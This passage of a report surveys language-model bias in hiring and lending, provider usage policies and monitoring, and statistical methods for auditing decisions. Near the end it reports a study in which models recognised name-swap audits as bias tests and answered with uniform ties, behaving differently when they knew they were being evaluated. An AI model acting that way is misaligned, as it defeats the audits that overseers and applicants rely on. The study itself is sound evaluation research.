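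An employer that uses Claude or GPT through the provider's service has no access to the activations, so only the provider could apply the remedy. Someone also has to identify the trait that the remedy should target. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had a language model suggest traits that might affect a decision, then tested each one by adding it to applications and removing it. Using the résumés from Karvonen and Marks's study, they again found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black candidates. They also found that QwQ-32B favoured applicants with better Spanish by 4 points, and that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for members of minority religions 3.7 points more often. An edit for race and gender is not designed to remove the language or religion gap.

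Ordinary training may hide a bias without removing it. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White, and found no racial gap in approvals. But the difference between the model's internal representations of the two versions grew from layer to layer. When they amplified that difference 5 to 40 times and added it back at the middle layers, they reversed nearly all of the decisions they targeted. Because the amplification was so large, the experiment shows that the difference can change a decision, not that it does so for ordinary applicants. It still suggests how a model that passes a simple test could make biased decisions when the prompt changes.

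### Fourteen models on the same applications

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested how hiring bias has changed across generations of models. They created four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings in the United States, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview. Thirteen of them also judged 48,048 pairs that differed in gender.

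The table gives results for eight of the models. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means the model favoured White or male applicants. The last column gives the share of Black–White pairs in which the two applicants received different answers.

| Model | Release | Race gap | Gender gap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
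| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 | −1.85 | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 | −0.53 | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | −1.04 | −0.63 | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured White applicants by more than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black applicants and four showed no clear racial gap. Two of those nine results were weak enough to be chance findings, given the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models tested for gender favoured women.

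The gap can be near zero even when the name changes the answer some applicants receive. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers to the two applicants in 7.4% of pairs, a larger share than GPT-3.5-turbo, but it favoured each race about equally often, so the differences roughly cancelled out on average.

### Progress or overcorrection

Those who see progress can point out that in 11 of the 13 later models, the racial gap is smaller than the 1.6 points found among human recruiters in the field experiment. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) makes a broader comparison, with 29 models and 177 occupations. In past experiments, human employers gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified White candidates, and disabled candidates 41% fewer than non-disabled ones. Models that had been through post-training,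 the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, favoured Black candidates by 9% and disfavoured disabled candidates by 6%.

Those who see overcorrection object that a qualified person who loses an interview because of race or gender is wronged equally whichever group the model favours. Gao and colleagues take this view, and suggest that post-training first pushed models past neutrality and is now bringing them back, as in the sequence of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 for OpenAI's models. The evidence for that return comes largely from one company's models, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has one of the largest gaps in favour of Black applicants.

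The best evidence on the cause comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared ten models before and after post-training. Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These increases are less alarming than they sound, because the models had barely responded to anything in the applications beforehand. Post-training also increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%, so the advantages for women and Black candidates grew somewhat faster than the weight of qualifications, while the disability penalty grew more slowly.

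Overcorrection seems to describe the results for race and gender better, since the gaps are now reversed and post-training enlarged them. It doesn't describe the results for disability, where the models still disfavour the group that human employers disfavour. Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. In the safety portion of that data, texts that argue for equal standing were 34% less common for disabled people than for women and 40% less common than for racial groups. A provider's attempt to correct bias may therefore do least for groups neglected in its training data.

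Correcting a model's bias in one task may also fail to correct it in another. The Gemma model in Rickman's care study left women's illnesses out of its summaries, which could lead to women receiving less care, while the Gemma models in Karvonen and Marks's study favoured women for interviews. A provider that removed the bias from its model's hiring decisions would still have to check the model's summaries.

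### A preference for machine-written résumés

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested for a form of unfairness unrelated to an applicant's race or gender, in which models favour résumés that they wrote themselves. The study used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. Each model wrote a new opening summary for every résumé from the rest of its text, then chose between its own summary and the human one without being told which was which.

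The researchers adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé. They measured self-preference as the probability that the model chose its own summary minus the probability that it chose the human-written one. The larger models scored between 67% and 82%. GPT-4o, at 82%, would choose its own summary about 91 times in 100. In a smaller test with 18 human judges, the three models still tended to choose their own version when the judges thought the human-written one was better.

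The pattern was weaker between models. After the same adjustments, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12%, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Some of the effect may therefore be a preference for machine-written prose in general.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each round, five candidates each submitted two résumés, one with the human summary and one with a summary by the evaluating model, and the model picked four of the ten for interview. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in more than their prose, so the advantage would probably be smaller in practice. But it would go to people who happened to use the same model as the employer, and a model that completely ignored race and gender could still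 favor them.

Instructions helped here, though unevenly. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut self-preference from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 70B. Combining the vote of each of the three models tested with those of two very small Llama models reduced self-preference to between 23% and 30%.

### Equal treatment and good choices

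A model that picked applicants at random would treat every group alike and be useless for hiring. Castleman and colleagues therefore tested whether models can identify the better candidate. For each of 186 job descriptions, they had language models write a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. They made a weaker version by removing one, two or three of those qualifications, and a stronger version by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. One candidate in each pair had all of the other's relevant qualifications and at least one more, so the right choice was known in advance.

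Nine models compared the pairs and could decline to choose. The table shows how often five of them picked the better candidate. Each range covers two sets of résumés, one written by Claude and one by Gemini.

| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
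| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The first column probably matters most for a popular vacancy, where many applicants have nearly the same qualifications. Results were on average 9 points lower when the researchers repeated the test with real résumés. Most models' errors were refusals to choose, which a recruiter could settle by reading both applications. Llama 3.1 8B more often picked the weaker candidate. This is a reason for caution about the majority vote, in which two even smaller Llama models can outvote a large one.

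The two audits show that a model can do well on fairness or accuracy without doing well on the other. Llama 3.3 70B had no clear racial gap in Gao and colleagues' audit, yet it identified the better of two close candidates no more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate model in Castleman and colleagues' test, but when it had to choose between equally qualified candidates, it selected some groups more often than others. Across the models, White men had the lowest selection rates in these choices. GPT-5 combined high accuracy with almost equal selection rates.

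Both kinds of test use invented choices, and no employer acts on the model's answers. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2023, when they warned that even a good score on their own test was not enough to justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

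## The view that the provider should govern what its model is used for

Supporters of this view want providers to forbid the most dangerous uses of their models and attach conditions to others, because neither a filter nor further training can guarantee that people will use an output fairly. Providers can set these rules in a *usage policy*, the terms on which they let customers use their models. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), for example, barred businesses from using its products to make automated decisions about a person's employability, housing or creditworthiness. That rule was already in place when Anthropic's researchers warned in 2023 that a good score on their discrimination test did not justify using a model for high-stakes decisions.

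A usage rule applies to what the customer does with a text, unlike a content rule, which applies to the text itself. Suppose an employer asks a model to pick 12 of 400 job applicants. If a recruiter reads the applications, corrects the model's mistakes and tells the applicants that AI was involved, the employer complies with both Anthropic's and OpenAI's current rules on such decisions. If the employer's software immediately rejects the other 388 applicants, the employer breaks both companies' rules, even though the model picked the same 12 people.

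The main attraction of this approach is its reach. A few providers supply the models behind many vendors' products, and a provider's terms apply wherever a customer obtains its model. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that a business that gets Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud has to follow the same rules as one that buys it from Anthropic. The rules also cover the end users of products that contain Claude, so an employer that buys a screening tool built on it has to comply even if it has never dealt with Anthropic.

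### The current rules on high-stakes decisions

Anthropic's rewritten *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November 2026, and OpenAI's rewritten *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. Each company requires a person to check certain uses of its models, but Anthropic specifies much more about when and how.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule covers | Automated actions and decisions that materially affect a person, in areas such as employment, credit and insurance | Recommendations in 11 listed areas, including employment, credit and insurance |
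| Who must review | A human, with no stated qualifications | A person with relevant training or experience, who can change the recommendation and remains responsible for it |
| Whether the person affected must be told | Not part of this rule | Yes, though the customer need not name the model |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for partners that OpenAI approves | Internal summaries and analysis, some favourable decisions, and tailored contracts with some governments |

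In employment, Anthropic's rule covers screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, as well as promotion, pay, shifts and dismissal. In lending, it covers approving or refusing a loan, setting its amount or rate, and producing a credit score for such a decision. The reviewer has to examine the recommendation "meaningfully" before anyone acts on it.

Where the law allows, Anthropic lets customers skip human review for some decisions that are wholly favourable to the person, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit. A partial approval doesn't count, so a council could let Claude grant a public service in full but would need a person to review a reduced offer. Hiring and lending decisions are not exempt. The exemption speeds up help for people entitled to it, but it could also create a disparity. If a model recommended full approval more often for men than for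 equally needy women, the women would have to wait for a reviewer more often.

### How the wording changed

OpenAI used to learn what a developer intended to build before the product reached the public. According to the changelog in its current policy, in October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval, and the following month it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It would instead look for violations with automated and manual methods. In February 2023, it combined its separate rules on uses and on content into one policy.

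OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025, prohibited "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". The word "decisions" was still there on 26 July 2026, when ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, captured the page. In an update published on 21 October 2026, OpenAI replaced "decisions" with "actions", which it defined to include decisions, transactions, submissions and other steps that materially affect a person's rights or other important interests.

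The new wording suits agents, which can act as well as advise. An agent that withdraws a job offer or submits a loan application takes a consequential step, but under the old wording a customer could argue that this step was not a decision. OpenAI's separate guidance on agents, *Using Operator in line with our policies*, also prohibits automated decisions about credit, employment and housing without human involvement.

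Anthropic's rules have changed more. The 2023 policy prohibited automated employment, housing and credit decisions, and required human review only for legal, medical and financial advice to consumers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June of that year, replaced the prohibition with conditions. Businesses could use Claude for résumé screening and loan approvals if a qualified professional reviewed any decision about an individual and the business disclosed its use of AI. In *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), Anthropic explained that its products could help organisations make decisions, but that some decisions have serious consequences for individuals and require special expertise.

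The conditions then seemed to narrow. In *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic wrote that they applied when outputs were "consumer-facing, and not for business to business interactions". An employer could reasonably have concluded that a tool used only by its own recruiters was exempt. But an earlier version of the review clause, which ConductAtlas preserved, covers subjective decision-making "directly affecting individuals or consumers", which includes a decision to reject a job applicant.

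Anthropic's November 2026 *Usage Policy* settles much of this by applying the conditions to "anyone" who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation, and no longer limiting them to consumer-facing outputs. Anthropic presents most of the revision as clarification. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes new examples and clearer requirements for high-risk uses, and Cornelißen reports the company's position that the duties are the same. But in practice, an employer that had relied on the 2025 announcement has a new duty to review and disclose.

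### Whether an employer's own screening tool is covered

An internal tool that ranks or rejects applicants is now clearly within Anthropic's rule, even if only recruiters see the ranking. A qualified person has to review the ranking, and the applicants have to be told that AI helped produce it.

The policy is less clear about how much the reviewer has to read. If the tool ranks 400 applicants, a recruiter might study the top 30 and reject the other 370 without reading their applications. The recruiter has in one sense examined the ranking, but a strict reading would require a review of the rejections too, since Anthropic lists rejecting candidates as a high-risk recommendation in its own right. An employer that wanted to save time would probably prefer the looser reading.

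Tools that only summarise applications are harder to classify. Anthropic exempts "internal drafting, research, summarization, or analysis" that is not the final recommendation. The employer whose recruiter chose interviewees from short summaries could claim the exemption because the model recommended nobody, even though its omissions affected the choice. If a council used Claude to write care summaries like those in Rickman's study, the same exemption could apply, because the care manager would make the decision.

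Anthropic has a sensible reason for the exemption. Without it, a lawyer would need a formal review and a disclosure notice for routine work such as getting a summary of a long file. But the exemption is based on the assumption that a summary has little influence on the recommendation that follows, and the care study casts doubt on this.

OpenAI has no similar exemption for summaries, but its rule forbids only automation without human review. When a recruiter reads the summaries and chooses whom to invite, a human is making the decision, so this use probably complies as well. OpenAI separately prohibits evaluating people based on their social behaviour or personal traits. That prohibition could cover a tool that scores applicants' personalities from their answers, even when a recruiter reviews every score.

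Neither company sets a test for unequal results. Anthropic prohibits discrimination based on protected attributes such as race, gender and disability, and both companies tell customers that their rules don't replace the law. But an employer could meet the review requirement by checking every recommendation, disclose its use of AI, and still invite men to interview more often than equally qualified women. That might violate the ban on discrimination, but the provider would need the employer's hiring figures to find out.

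### What a provider can see in an account

A provider can check some uses by examining a customer's account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with violence, describes human reviewers who can act on a flagged case or dismiss it. If they find a serious violation, the company can disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones, though the user can appeal.

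The same method can uncover harmful uses even when each request looks harmless. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI reports that an investigation of social media posts written with ChatGPT led to a supposed think tank in Israel, a website with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. A request to edit an essay about sovereignty would hardly have justified a ban, but the website the accounts were promoting and their connections to one another revealed the purpose.

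A hiring tool would leave different evidence. Suppose it sends the provider 400 requests in an hour, each containing a résumé and an instruction to answer "advance" or "reject". An investigator who read a few of them would know that the customer was screening applicants and that the rule on review applied. But the requests would look the same whether a recruiter checked every answer or the employer's software acted on them automatically. Any review would take place in the employer's system, and there is no public website for the investigator to visit.

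The provider can see more when the model acts as an agent. If Claude or ChatGPT sends the rejection emails, the instruction to send them passes through the provider's service, and a recruiter's approval might too. OpenAI's change from "decisions" to "actions" may therefore make its rule somewhat easier to enforce. But a record of the approval doesn't show whether the recruiter read the application before approving the rejection.

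### Clio and hierarchical summarisation

No team could read all the conversations that pass through a popular model. Anthropic's researchers have described two methods that use a language model to condense large numbers of them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) looks for patterns across many users, in four steps:

1. A model extracts the main features of each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out identifying details.
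2. A program converts these descriptions into lists of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. A model writes a title and a summary for each group. The system discards groups that contain too few users or conversations, to protect privacy.
4. A model arranges the groups into broader categories, which an analyst can browse without reading the conversations.

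The analysts don't have to know in advance what they are looking for. In one case, Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam meant to raise websites' rankings in search results. The individual conversations did not look like clear violations, but their similarity suggested abuse.

*Monitoring Computer Use via Hierarchical Summarization* (2025), also from Anthropic, describes a way to monitor models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A model summarises each interaction, then summarises those summaries to give a human reviewer an overview of how people are using the system. The overview can reveal harm that exists only in the aggregate. In a click farm, for example, a customer has the model click on advertisements thousands of times to earn money fraudulently, but each click looks ordinary on its own.

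In hiring, a provider could use these methods to learn that many customers were screening résumés, or that one customer's requests were almost all instructions to accept or reject people. This would help it decide which accounts to contact about the review requirement. Clio is better suited to detecting use across many customers, since its minimum group sizes would tend to hide a practice peculiar to one employer. An overview of a single customer's interactions is better suited to finding such a practice.

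Unequal treatment would be harder to find. A provider that kept the outputs could count how often its model recommended men and women. But it would usually lack the employer's final decisions, and the applicants would differ in qualifications as well as gender. To protect privacy, Clio also removes names, which are a common clue to gender and race. Both methods also depend on a model's summary. If the summary left out an instruction to avoid older applicants, the reviewer would see what looked like an ordinary recruitment tool.

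The published cases are thus good evidence that providers can detect coordinated abuse, but much weaker evidence that they can enforce rules on hiring and lending. When Anthropic explained the 2026 revision, the new patterns of misuse it cited were in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance.

### The dispute with the US Defense Department

How well a provider's rules work also depends on whether it can keep to them when an important customer objects. Anthropic faced this problem in early 2026, when it refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to ConductAtlas, the Defense Department had designated the company a supply chain risk to national security by 27 February. This designation lets the department exclude a supplier from its contracts.

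Anthropic challenged the designation in court, with mixed results. In August, a federal judge in Northern California ruled in the company's favour, finding that its products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). According to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*, the retaliation was for Anthropic's public criticism of the administration's position in contract negotiations.

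On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion, holding that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security concerns to exclude Claude (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). The court found "ample support" for the supply chain risk label, though one judge dissented, and Anthropic was weighing its options (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The ruling upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

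The consequences reached other customers too. In *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, published by Law360, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that used Claude only to sort invoices might therefore have reason to drop it because of a disagreement about weapons.

The dispute shows that a provider can hold to its usage policy even at considerable loss to itself, as Anthropic did. But Anthropic could only withhold its own model. It could not stop the Pentagon from seeking the same service elsewhere, so the outcome then depends on what other providers allow. OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships also rule out mass domestic surveillance and high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, including decisions to use force. If competitors keep similar limits,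 a customer gains less by switching.

The case is a poor guide to detecting prohibited uses, because the two sides disagreed openly about uses they had discussed in negotiations. An employer that wanted to reject applicants without human review would have no reason to negotiate, since it could agree to the terms and ignore them, or quietly choose a model with looser terms.

Anthropic's current policy allows the company to sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority, if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI can also grant exceptions to particular partners, and it requires its approval for national security and law enforcement uses. For these customers, OpenAI has in effect returned to the advance review that it gave up for ordinary developers in 2022. A provider that reviewed hiring and lending tools in a similar way would learn much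 more about how customers intended to use its model, but it would have to assess a very large number of tools.

### Objections to the provider as gatekeeper

Critics object that a provider rarely sees the decision it is trying to govern. Defenders of the view can reply that a rule may change behaviour even when the provider can't check compliance. Cornelißen notes that once a policy states a duty explicitly, a company's clients or its own legal department can hold the company to it. A cautious employer may therefore introduce a review without hearing from Anthropic. The rule has the least effect on careless employers, who are also the most likely to reject applicants on the model's ranking alone.

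The disclosure requirement could help with this, since an applicant who knows that AI was involved has a reason to ask how. But the employer doesn't have to name Anthropic or Claude, so an applicant who suspects unfair treatment might not know which provider to complain to. The provider would then lose one of its few sources of information from outside the customer's account. Requiring the employer to name the provider would add little burden and make the rule easier to enforce.

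Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, observes that Anthropic previously reserved the right to suspend customers if it learned of a violation, and now reserves the right to do so if it suspects one. It has also added warnings and limits on use as milder responses. The lower standard of evidence makes sense for a company that can seldom prove what happened in an employer's office, but an honest employer could lose a tool because its traffic looked suspicious. Suspending an account also does nothing for applicants the employer has already rejected.

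Monitoring how a model is used can conflict with customers' wish for privacy. Job applications and loan files contain people's addresses, incomes and sometimes their health problems, and the people who wrote them did not expect the staff of an AI company to read them. Clio-style grouping partly addresses this, because analysts can study patterns without opening individual conversations. But to enforce a rule, the provider eventually has to identify an account and establish what its owner did. The provider could instead ask the customer for evidence of its review process, such as how often reviewers change the model's recommendations. That would involve far less personal data, though the provider would have to trust the customer's figures.

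The provider of an open-weight model may have no traffic to monitor. A licence can prohibit automated hiring decisions, but the provider can't see whether a deployer that runs the model itself complies. Supporters of usage policies can fairly reply that many organisations will still prefer a ready-made service, and that rules covering them are worth having. The weakness is still serious because switching to an open-weight model is easiest for technically capable deployers who want to avoid scrutiny.

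Critics also question a private company's authority to decide whether an employer or an elected government may pursue a lawful use. A provider can answer that suppliers commonly refuse some kinds of business, and that laws can take years to catch up with a new technology. This answer is weaker when a handful of companies supply most of the best models, because customers then have few alternatives and the companies' terms work much like regulations that nobody voted for.

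The history of Anthropic's rules gives this objection some force. In a little over three years, the company prohibited automated hiring decisions, permitted them with conditions, said those conditions would apply more narrowly, and then extended them to everyone. Each version may have been reasonable at the time, but job applicants had no say in any of them and could have gained or lost the protection of a human reviewer when the employer's supplier revised its terms. Legal duties on providers and deployers would be harder to change in this way.

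## The view that the decision is the thing to check

Supporters of this view would start with the hiring and lending figures that providers rarely see. They want employers, lenders and councils to compare the people who applied with those who got the job, loan or care, and to investigate the software if the comparison shows a problem. This *decision-level audit* examines who received what, rather than what the model wrote.

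### "AI safety is not a model property"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI safety is not a model property* in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, in 2024. They argue that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people deploy it, so studying the model alone can seldom settle whether it is safe. Their main example is the phishing email, which tricks people into opening a malicious link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline, as many honest work emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model never receives. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put most defences where the attack arrives, such as in email scanners.

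A similar view is common in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how whole systems fail. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) cites Nancy Leveson, a leading figure in the field, who argues that claims about a program's safety mean nothing without the context in which it operates. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) adds that scores on model tests often don't predict how a system performs in use.

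A loan summary, like a phishing email, is ordinary text whose harm comes from how it is used. A phisher hides a purpose, and a model that knew the full plan could refuse to help. But a lender may have no bad purpose and may not know that its summaries cause some applicants to be denied loans. Even a model that knew everything about one application could not detect a disparity that exists only across many applicants. For harm through use, the argument for checking decisions therefore depends less on hidden intentions than on the need to compare people.

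Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is mainly about misuse, and they think its argument applies "less strongly" to problems such as bias. They accept that some material, such as AI-generated sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so models should refuse to produce it. They also accept that aligning models has some value, and that it makes sense to study the model when people rely too heavily on flawed legal or medical advice. The last point matters for the care summaries, because a manager who trusts a skewed summary is relying on a flawed output in much the same way.

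In his reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) grants that the essay makes several important points but argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of deployment, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. Readers who commented on the essay applied the objection to bias. One argued that developers can and should look for bias in their models, and either fix it or warn the companies that build on them. Another pointed out that an unsafe model can still cause harm, even if a safe model may not be enough for safety.

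The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, and the hiring evidence supports a position between them. Post-training changed how models treated women and Black candidates in Wang and colleagues' comparison, so the model matters. But in Karvonen and Marks's tests, details of a real employer were enough to bring a gap back. A better model should reduce the harm, but an employer still has to check its decisions to know how much remains.

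### Selection rates and impact ratios

The simplest audit needs two numbers for each group, the number of people who applied and the number who passed. A group's *selection rate* is

*s* = number who passed ÷ number who applied.

Its *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group:

*r* = *s*₁ / *s*₂,

where *s*₁ is the rate of the group under examination and *s*₂ the highest rate. As *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* explains, US guidance treats a ratio below 0.8 as *adverse impact* if the difference is also statistically significant. To test this, the auditor calculates

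*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants and *p* is the selection rate of the two groups combined. The denominator estimates how much the gap would vary by chance if both groups had the same prospects. A *z* of 1.96 or more in either direction would then occur about 5% of the time.

In the earlier résumé example, the recruiter invited 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, which gives an impact ratio of 0.70 and a *z* of −2.06. Those decisions meet both conditions for adverse impact, even though every summary was accurate and passed the guard model.

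Each condition corrects a weakness in the other. If 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women pass, *z* is −2.83, but the ratio is 0.96 and the difference is small in practice. With only a few applicants, the ratio can be far below 0.8 by chance. A ratio below 0.8 also doesn't prove discrimination. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) note that the US employment regulator itself calls the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb".

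Some automated hiring tools score applicants without deciding who passes. For these tools, the yearly bias audit required by New York City's Local Law 144 measures the share of each group that scores above the median. That share may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. If an employer interviews only the top 20 of 1,000 applicants, men could get nearly all the interviews even if men and women are equally likely to score above the median.

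### Two jobs in one audit

The result also depends on which decisions an auditor groups together. Suppose an employer uses the same tool to fill two jobs, with 100 White and 100 Black applicants for each.

| | White applicants who pass | Black applicants who pass | Impact ratio of the less selected group | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | −2.55 |
| Job 2 | 50% | 55% | 0.91 | −0.71 |
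| Both jobs pooled | 55% | 48.5% | 0.88 | −1.30 |

For job 1, 102 of the 200 applicants pass, so *p* is 0.51. The expected chance variation is √(0.51 × 0.49 × 0.02), or about 0.071, and dividing the gap of −0.18 by this gives −2.55. Job 1 therefore shows adverse impact against Black applicants. The results for job 2 slightly favour them, and when the auditor pools the jobs, the combined figures pass both tests. But a Black applicant for job 1 gains nothing from a better chance at a job they didn't apply for.

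Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose a screening tool passes 60% of both male and female applicants for one job and 20% of both for another. If 80 of 100 men apply for the easier job and 80 of 100 women for the harder one, 52% of the men and 28% of the women pass overall. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although men and women pass at the same rate within each job. The auditor might still ask why so few women applied for the easier job, but changing the screening tool would not fix that.

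US guidance assesses adverse impact job by job, so *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* tested each position separately. It found adverse impact in some positions even though pymetrics's pooled rates passed. New York's rules allow more pooling. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an audit there must use historical data, but in some circumstances the data can come from other employers that use the same tool. This helps a small company with few applicants, but strong results at other employers could hide a problem in its own hiring.

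### Testing with counterfactual pairs

Selection rates compare different people, who may have different qualifications. Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem by comparing two versions of the same applicant. Economists used the method on employers long before language models existed. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, trace it to a 2004 experiment in which résumés with White-sounding names received more callbacks than matched résumés with Black-sounding names. In the largest such study, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. Because the applications went to real employers, these experiments tested the whole selection process, including recruiters. Gao and colleagues copied the large study's design as closely as they could, including its mix of companies, but had only a model judge the applicants.

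Agarwal and colleagues built their pairs from real mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They kept the applicant's income, debts and loan the same, and changed only the neighbourhood's income relative to the metropolitan area and the share of its residents from minorities. For each application from a minority neighbourhood, they looked for the mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with the closest relative income, and dropped the application if the incomes differed by more than 10%. This left 8,373 pairs. The neighbourhoods' incomes could still differ slightly, so race may not explain every change in a decision.

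An auditor then sorts the pairs by the two decisions. Here is an invented result for 1,000 pairs:

| | White-neighbourhood version approved | White-neighbourhood version denied |
|---|---|---|
| Minority-neighbourhood version approved | 620 | 30 |
| Minority-neighbourhood version denied | 50 | 300 |

*McNemar's test* uses only the pairs in which the decision changed. If the neighbourhood had no systematic effect, those 80 pairs should split about evenly. With *b* = 50 and *c* = 30, the test gives

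(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*) = 19² / 80 ≈ 4.5,

which is above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Yashwant and colleagues switch to an exact calculation when fewer than 25 decisions change.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. The model denied 35% of the minority-neighbourhood versions and 33% of the others. If those rates came from two unrelated groups of 1,000 applicants, *z* would be only about 0.9, and an auditor would have no reason for concern.

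The auditor should also report the *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the decision changed, which is 8% here. If the 80 changes had split 40 to 40, McNemar's test would have detected no difference, yet 80 decisions would still have depended on the neighbourhood. GPT-5.4-mini showed this pattern in Gao and colleagues' test.

Large audits need a further correction because they involve many tests. Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, calculated nine measures for each of ten versions of their résumés. Ninety tests at the 5% level would produce four or five false alarms on average even if the tool treated everyone alike. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which requires stronger evidence for each result as the number of tests grows.

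Their design could hide a bias because they ranked résumés with a given alteration only against others with the same alteration. If a model took the same number of points off every résumé that mentioned a disability, the order would stay the same and the flip rate would be zero. Their comparison of scores would still show the drop, which is a good reason to check the scores as well as the shortlist.

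Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, asked five recent models to rank candidates for hiring, lending and medical triage. When four applications differed only in names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed. The models were afterwards asked to describe in their own words what such a request was for, and 89% of the time they called it a fairness or bias test. An employer can't infer much from these ties about how a model would treat candidates with different qualifications.

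Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the audit. They varied the candidates' qualifications and rotated the names so that each race appeared equally often at every level of quality and in every place on the list. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect about as large as any the researchers measured for race or gender. An auditor who always listed the White candidate first could therefore mistake the effect of order for racial bias.

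They also planted known disparities in the triage rankings to see whether their method would find them. It recovered 0.48 places of a planted 0.50-place gap, but could not reliably distinguish a 0.10-place gap from zero. Without such a control, finding no disparity could mean either that the model is fair or that the test is too weak.

### Auditing each stage

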